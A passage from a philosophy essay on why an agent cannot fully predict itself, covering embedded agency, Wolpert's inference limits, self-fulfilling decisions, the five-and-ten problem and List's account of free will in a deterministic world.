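The test in the last row is practical because many place cells cover each place. An experimenter could activate one set of cells for the reward place, then a different set for the same place, then an equally large set for another place. If the first two sets made the mouse lick and the third didn't, the place represented would better meet List and Menzies's conditions for making the difference than the exact set of cells would. Kim could reply, as he could about the monkeys' firing rates, that the cause is a neural property the first two sets share, such as their connections to other parts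 of the brain.

To distinguish Fodor's inner-structure view from Dennett's real-pattern view, we would want to know how much else changes when a few cells are activated. A mouse that thinks it is at the reward place should also slow down, look for the spout, and afterwards run the distance that would remain from there. If activating the cells changed all these behaviours together, that would favour Fodor's view, though Dennett's allows for it too. It wouldn't show that the mouse thinks in sentences, because place cells could have these effects as parts of a map.

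Baumgartner's objection applies here too. Robinson's and Ramirez's teams changed what the cells represented only by making them fire, so no experiment of this kind can decide between Kim and the defenders of difference-making. But the experiments could still have produced evidence against the view that content matters. If Ramirez's mice had frozen as much in the third box as in the first, that would have meant that the shocks had made them generally fearful, and that what the reactivated cells represented made no difference to where they froze.

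## Why a system cannot fully predict itself, and what that leaves of its choices

When Jennie pictures the fruit bowl she will come home to, she has to include herself in the picture. What will be in the bowl depends on what she buys, which depends on what she is picturing now. A rat looking ahead down a maze has an easier task, because its expectations don't move the walls.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He watches it on a screen, acts on it with a controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind. He never has to think about his own brain, because his brain isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and no screen or controller separates her from it. Emmy is what Demski and Garrabrant call an embedded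 agent, and so is Jennie.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is like Alexei. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times as much weight. It discards the programs that don't match its observations so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. But no computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so the worlds it considers never include one with AIXI in it.

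There are several arguments that Emmy can't fully predict herself, and they rule out different things. One is that, as Demski and Garrabrant write, "an agent can't fit inside its own head". Others are that she would be too slow, or that she would contradict herself.

### Too small

A row of eight switches has 256 possible states, and the first three switches have eight. If someone uses those three as a record of the whole row, each of their states must stand for 32 states of the row. In general, a part with fewer bits than the whole can't have a different state for every state of the whole.

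Thomas Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) argues that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system is deterministic. An example shows roughly why. Suppose a system consists of eight switches, and the first three make up the observer. If the other five can change while the first three stay as they are, the first three can't record the change.

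But a part can contain a correct description of the whole without being able to tell every possible state apart. Consider this instruction:

- Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out all of it, including the quotation. A program can print its own code in the same way. It stores only part of its code as text, but uses that text twice, once to print the stored part and once to work out the rest. So a system can have its own full code, and the slogan about heads is too strong.

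A whole world may have a short description too. For example, the rule and starting pattern of a Game of Life might fit on a postcard even if the grid later fills with trillions of cells. *Embedded World-Models*, a web text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and initial conditions yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

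Most states have no short description, because there are far fewer short strings than states. Fewer than one state in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the state written out in full. If the exact arrangement of molecules in Jennie's brain is typical, a small part of her brain could not hold a description of it. But in a deterministic world with simple laws and a simple beginning, every later state follows from a short description of both. An agent in such a world might still lack the time to work out the state.

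### Too slow

Suppose a computer has access to its own code, and an engineer asks it what it will be doing at its thousandth step. It starts simulating itself from the beginning. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, then by its thousandth step it has simulated only its first hundred. The simulated computer is also running a simulation, which has reached step ten. The narrator of *Tristram Shandy* falls behind in the same way, covering only the first day of his life in a year of writing.

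To compute its future state before reaching it, the computer would have to simulate each step in less than one step. This is possible for some systems because they have a regularity that can be used as a shortcut. For example, starting from 0, the four-state system goes to 1, then 2, then back to 0, so it is at 0 after 999 steps and at 1 after 1,000. But no shortcut works for every system. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish.

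*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) reports that the physicist Seth Lloyd has applied this to decisions. If people are like computers, no general method could tell them whether they will ever reach a decision. They also generally can't find out what they will decide without doing something at least as complex as deciding. Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free.

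The limit on speed applies only to exact self-prediction by simulation. Jennie knows she will probably choose a peach over a radish, because she knows what she likes. Someone with a faster computer could also simulate her whole deliberation before she finished it.

### Caught in a contradiction

Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. It lights red if given the forecast "green", and green if given the forecast "red". Such a box would be easy to build. The table shows the four ways a box could respond to these forecasts.

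| After the forecast "green" | After the forecast "red" | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | "Green" |
| Red | Red | "Red" |
| Green | Red | Either |
| Red | Green | Neither |

Only the contrary box in the last row has no correct forecast. Anyone who overhears the forecast and keeps quiet can still easily predict what the box will do. Jennie could behave like this box. If her flatmate announces that she will have a peach, she may take a biscuit to annoy him. He could have been right if he had instead written "peach" on a slip of paper and hidden it.

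Karl Popper argued in 1950 that prediction has limits in classical physics too, which made quantum unpredictability seem less novel. In 1960 Donald MacKay considered a person who learns a prediction of her own choice. Her brain would change if she believed it, so a prediction that was correct before she heard it might be wrong afterwards. MacKay claimed that the prediction couldn't take this effect into account. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, replies that this is untrue, because engineers have well-established methods for such calculations. The table supports Wolpert, since a forecaster who knows how a box responds can allow for the effect in every row but the last. But MacKay still has a point in the third row, because either forecast would come true if the box received it, so neither shows what the box is bound to do.

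Wolpert has turned the contradiction into a theorem about any device that observes, predicts, remembers or controls. He describes the device by two functions on the set of possible histories of the universe. X is how someone has set the device up, including which question it faces, and Y is its answer, yes or no. The device "infers" some quantity if

- for each possible value of the quantity there is a setup x such that, in every history where X = x, the answer is yes exactly when the quantity has that value

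*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an example with only three possible histories, restated here as a weather forecast.

| History | Question | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will it be cloudy? | Yes | Cloudy |
| 2 | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |
| 3 | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |

This device infers the weather because its answer is correct in every history. Under this definition, a device can infer something even if it is right by accident. No history contains a clear sky after the question "Will it be clear?", so the device would be right even if it always answered no to that question.

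Even by this standard, every device fails on at least one question. If we ask it "Will you answer no to this question?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. This proof holds in a finite deterministic universe and for a device with unlimited computing power. It also holds if the device answers after the event, or if someone has programmed the correct answer into it.

The question doesn't have to mention the computer. Suppose the computer will answer at eleven o'clock. We take all the states of the universe in which its screen shows "yes" at eleven, and use the laws of nature to work out the set of states they lead to at noon. We then ask the computer whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. If it answers yes, the universe will be inside the set, so the answer is wrong. If it answers no, the universe will be outside, as long as different states never lead to the same later state, so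 that answer is wrong too. In a deterministic world, this question about noon is also about the computer's answer.

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position, and so could calculate the entire future. Wolpert concludes that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts. Adding a second intellect to handle the questions the first can't answer wouldn't help, because we can treat the pair as one device and ask about their joint answer.

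Wolpert also proves that two separate devices can't both infer each other if any setup of one can be combined with any setup of the other. Suppose we ask Jennie's flatmate whether she is about to answer yes, and ask Jennie whether he is about to answer no. If he is right, their answers match, and if she is right, they differ, so they can't both be right. He can still predict what she will eat, and she can still predict when he will do the washing-up. Wolpert agrees that the limits often don't matter in practice. For any particular question, some device could answer it, but the theorem rules out a device that can answer all of them.

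### Determinism without a perfect predictor

The contrary box can seem to conflict with determinism. If the past and the laws fix which light comes on, a predictor who knew both should be able to announce which one it will be, yet the box will make the announcement false.

Ismael's solution has two parts. The first is that no predictor inside the world could know enough about the past. In Newton's physics, something else might interfere however many past events she knows about, so she also has to know that she has left nothing out. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so what happens here at noon tomorrow may depend on events nearly a light-day away, and no signal from them can have reached her yet. Ismael also says that these distant events are not yet fixed, because relativity doesn't determine whether they come before or after the present moment. Many philosophers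 draw the opposite conclusion from relativity, that past and future events are all equally real.

The other part is that the past affects the light only through the forecast. This seems to me to be most of the explanation. Suppose we seal the predictor and the box in a room and guarantee that nothing will get in. She no longer has to account for anything outside, but the box will still make her forecast wrong. This is consistent with determinism, because the laws and the state of the room fix what she says and which light comes on, but don't require the two to match.

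### Forecasts that allow for themselves

A forecaster can sometimes do better with probabilities. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if a published forecast put her at 0%, and loses one percentage point for every five points added to the forecast, because her supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, since she would get 48%, but a forecast of 50% would be right. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, because the output equals the input. If the result varies continuously with the forecast, there is always at least one fixed point.

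The contrary box's behaviour doesn't vary continuously with the forecast. If it lights red whenever the forecast gives green at least a 50% chance, and green otherwise, its behaviour jumps at 50% and no probability is correct. Game theorists deal with similar jumps by letting players act at random. If both players of rock-paper-scissors could predict each other and played to win, neither could settle on a correct forecast. If each instead chooses at random, playing every move a third of the time, both can know this and neither has a reason to change.

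Reflective oracles extend this idea to computation. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers that no program could compute. An ordinary oracle can determine whether ordinary programs will finish, but not whether programs that consult that oracle will. That would require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle, and it avoids contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

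Suppose the contrary box asks such an oracle whether the box's chance of lighting green is more than a half, then lights red if the answer is yes and green if it is no. The oracle must answer yes if the chance is more than a half and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the chance is exactly a half. If it always said yes, the box would always light red, and if it always said no, the box would always light green, so either answer would be wrong. If it says yes half the time, the box lights green half the time, so the chance is exactly a half and the random answer is allowed. The oracle is then right about the chance, but no one has learned which light will come on.

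Two papers from 2025 use reflective oracles to describe agents that predict themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* is mainly about players who learn to predict one another. They can do this if each initially gives some probability, however small, to what the others will actually do, which game theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange because each player's behaviour depends on predictions about the others. The paper constructs a class of strategies that meets this condition. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future actions.

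*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adapts AIXI so that it considers whole universes with the agent inside them. The agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. If it gives the true universe some probability at the start, its predictions approach the true probabilities. It can also treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two identical copies must each either cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate. But if someone changed one copy's action from outside, the other's would stay the same. The two choices match because they come from the same program, much as a falling barometer and a storm both come from low pressure.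 Critics therefore say that the agent mistakes evidence about its copy's choice for influence over that choice.

Unlike agents with reflective oracles, real agents have limited computing power and don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. Probability theory is little help to them, because it normally assumes that anyone who is certain of some axioms is also certain of every theorem that follows. MIRI reports that if such an agent simply updates on each new proof, its probabilities for unproved statements can swing wildly.

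In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a less demanding standard called logical induction. Someone's probabilities are usually considered consistent if no one can offer her a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. Logical induction considers only bets that someone could find with a reasonably quick calculation, so an agent can be unsure about a theorem without being irrational. Suppose the agent has to give a probability to the statement "tomorrow you will give this statement a probability below 80%". Being confident that the statement is true would make it false, and being confident that it is false would make it true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that over a series of such statements the agent's probabilities approach 80%. As with the box, the agent can have a reasonable attitude to the question without being able to answer it.

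### Deciding as a self-fulfilling forecast

If we can ask a device a question that it can't answer correctly, we can also ask it one that it can't get wrong. Ismael's example is "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Whatever the device displays is right, so it can choose its answer for reasons other than accuracy, such as what will happen as a result.

Ismael thinks decisions are like this. Jennie may not do what she decides, but she can't be wrong about what she is deciding, because her answer to the question of what to do is the decision. If she decides to buy peaches, she has good evidence that there will soon be peaches in the bowl. Elizabeth Anscombe asked how "I'm going to be sick" differs from "I'm going for a walk". On Ismael's account, the first is a forecast that Jennie bases on how she feels, while the second helps to make itself true. Jennie can't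 just wait to find out what she will decide, because waiting won't usually produce a decision.

For this reason Ismael rejects Lloyd's explanation of why people feel free. Even if Jennie had a quick way to calculate her decision, she could look at the result and then do something else. Lloyd's argument still applies to people who don't want to defy a prediction, because they may have no quicker way to find out what they will decide than to think it through. But Ismael's argument covers more cases, because it doesn't depend on how fast anyone can calculate.

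Her account explains why deciding feels different from predicting, and why the difference would remain in a deterministic world. It doesn't show that Jennie could have decided otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that determinism alarms people because it makes them think they are marionettes on strings that lead back to the distant past, whether or not anyone could use the strings to predict them.

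### The five-and-ten problem

To choose sensibly, an agent has to consider what would happen if it did something it won't in fact do. Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go by describing a program that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and whose only goal is to get more money. The program has access to its own code and the code of its world. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it takes the five, though we would expect it to take the ten.

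This happens because of how logicians use "if". They count "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the five, "if I take the ten I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the ten I become Pope". Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". The program can prove each of these steps:

1. If there is a proof of S, I will find it and take the five.
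2. I will then get five dollars, so the first half of S will be true. I won't take the ten, so the second half will be true as well.
3. So if there is a proof of S, then S is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if a system of this kind can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself. The program can therefore prove S, and it takes the five. More thinking wouldn't help, because S is true in the logician's sense, even though it doesn't show what would have happened if the program had taken the ten.

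Probabilities don't remove the problem. If an agent is certain that it will take the five, the chance that it takes the ten is zero. To work out what to expect if it took the ten, it would have to divide zero by zero. Allowing for a small chance of error avoids this, but the resulting estimate may be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Since the damage would have other terrible effects, the agent expects going right to turn out badly and keeps going left, even if the right path is better. In Woodward's terms, the cosmic ray isn't a proper intervention on the agent's choice of path, because it also affects what happens next in ways that don't depend on that choice.

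They also consider making the agent try each option occasionally, at moments it can't foresee, so that it can learn from experience what each option leads to. One way is to use the contrary box to make the agent do something different whenever it is too sure of what it will do. But an option may have different results when the agent takes it at random. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is very good at judging character. The interviewer won't foresee a single random theft, but he will notice if the applicant is the sort of person who steals. An agent that learned about stealing only from random thefts would underestimate how much being that sort of person hurts its chances of getting the job.

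People usually manage to take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant don't think anyone fully understands how, and they point out that most theories of what would have happened don't apply here. Those theories rely on possible situations in which the agent acts differently, but no possible situation contains a program with exactly this code, in exactly this world, taking the ten.

Jennie avoids the trap partly because she doesn't think about herself in that much detail. She thinks of herself as someone who could pick up either bill, and that description fits possible situations in which she picks up the ten. She also knows that what she would then have depends on which bill she took, not on why she took it. This suggests that a coarse description of an agent can allow alternatives that a complete one rules out, though an engineer would still have to work out which details to omit.

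### Several open options in a deterministic world

Christian List bases a theory of free will on a similar idea in *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (2014). Suppose Jennie is deciding between a peach and a biscuit. A complete physical description of the world up to now allows only one continuation, but a description of her beliefs, wants and thoughts up to now fits many exact physical states. Some of those might lead her to take the peach and others the biscuit. If so, her history at the level of agents has two possible continuations, just as coarse descriptions of other deterministic systems can have several.

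List holds that when we say Jennie can take the biscuit, we are describing the level of agents, since physics describes particles, not people with options. Psychologists and economists explain what people do by asking what they could do and then which option they preferred. List argues that if our best theories of human action require people to have several options, we have as much reason to believe in those options as in anything else our best theories require.

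One objection is that the two continuations only reflect our ignorance. Jennie is in one particular microstate, and anyone who knew which one could rule out either the peach or the biscuit. List replies that her psychological state is a complete description at its own level, not a vague report of her microstate. If we add the microstate, he argues, we are no longer asking what an agent can do.

List is right that the two continuations don't depend on what anyone knows. It is a fact about Jennie's brain whether slightly different patterns of firing, with the same beliefs and wants, would have led her to the biscuit. Someone who knew her exact microstate could know this too. But the fact concerns what would have happened if the past had been slightly different. People who believe that freedom requires more than one possible future from exactly the same past will say that List has described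 something other than freedom. I don't think his argument gives them a reason to change their minds, though it shows that determinism in physics doesn't rule out every useful sense of "she could have done otherwise".

List requires more for free will than open options, since a roulette wheel also has several possible continuations at a coarse level and isn't free. The person must also be an agent with goals, and her intentions must cause what she does, in the difference-making sense that he and Menzies defend. This causal requirement is in some tension with open options, because an intention makes the difference only if the action follows reliably from it, whereas open options require that her psychological history not settle the action. Both requirements can be met if her options are open before she forms the intention and her action follows reliably from it afterwards.

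But suppose Jennie loves peaches, has no reason to want a biscuit, and would take the peach in every microstate that fits her psychological history. Then her history has only one continuation, and List's definition seems to make her less free than someone who is undecided. He can reply that psychology distinguishes the options a person has from the one she will predictably choose, so Jennie could still take the biscuit, although she has no reason to. But then the biscuit is an option because she would take it if she wanted it, and explaining that doesn't require several continuations.

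### From a coarse self-description to real agents

MIRI notes that an agent in a world much bigger than itself needs high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, and that the agent has to appear in its own model. One might argue that agents are therefore real, because if no agent can plan without a coarse description of itself as an agent, that description must refer to something.

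The limits on self-prediction only partly support the premise. They show that Jennie has to leave something out when she plans, because she can't calculate everything her molecules will do, but they don't show that she must describe herself in terms of beliefs and wants. A coarse description might group her brain states as unhelpfully as C and D group the states of the four-state system. A simple agent, such as a thermostat or a bacterium, may not need any description of itself.

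Even if she couldn't do without the description, it might still be false. If people's brains were built so that they couldn't plan a journey without imagining that the Earth was flat, the Earth would still be round. The premise that no agent can do without the description also assumes that agents exist, so a sceptic like Churchland won't accept it. He could accept Wolpert's theorems, because they apply to any device that gives a yes-or-no answer, including one that is right only by accident.

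Other people's success in using the same description is better evidence that agents are real. When Jennie's flatmate guesses what she will buy, he isn't predicting himself, and the problem of the contrary box doesn't arise if he keeps his guess to himself. His guesses are usually right, and even if he could calculate what she will do next from her neurons, he would miss something by ignoring what she believes and wants, as Dennett's Martians would with the stockbroker. Jennie has to rely on this description when she plans because she can't calculate her own future, but that isn't what makes the description true.
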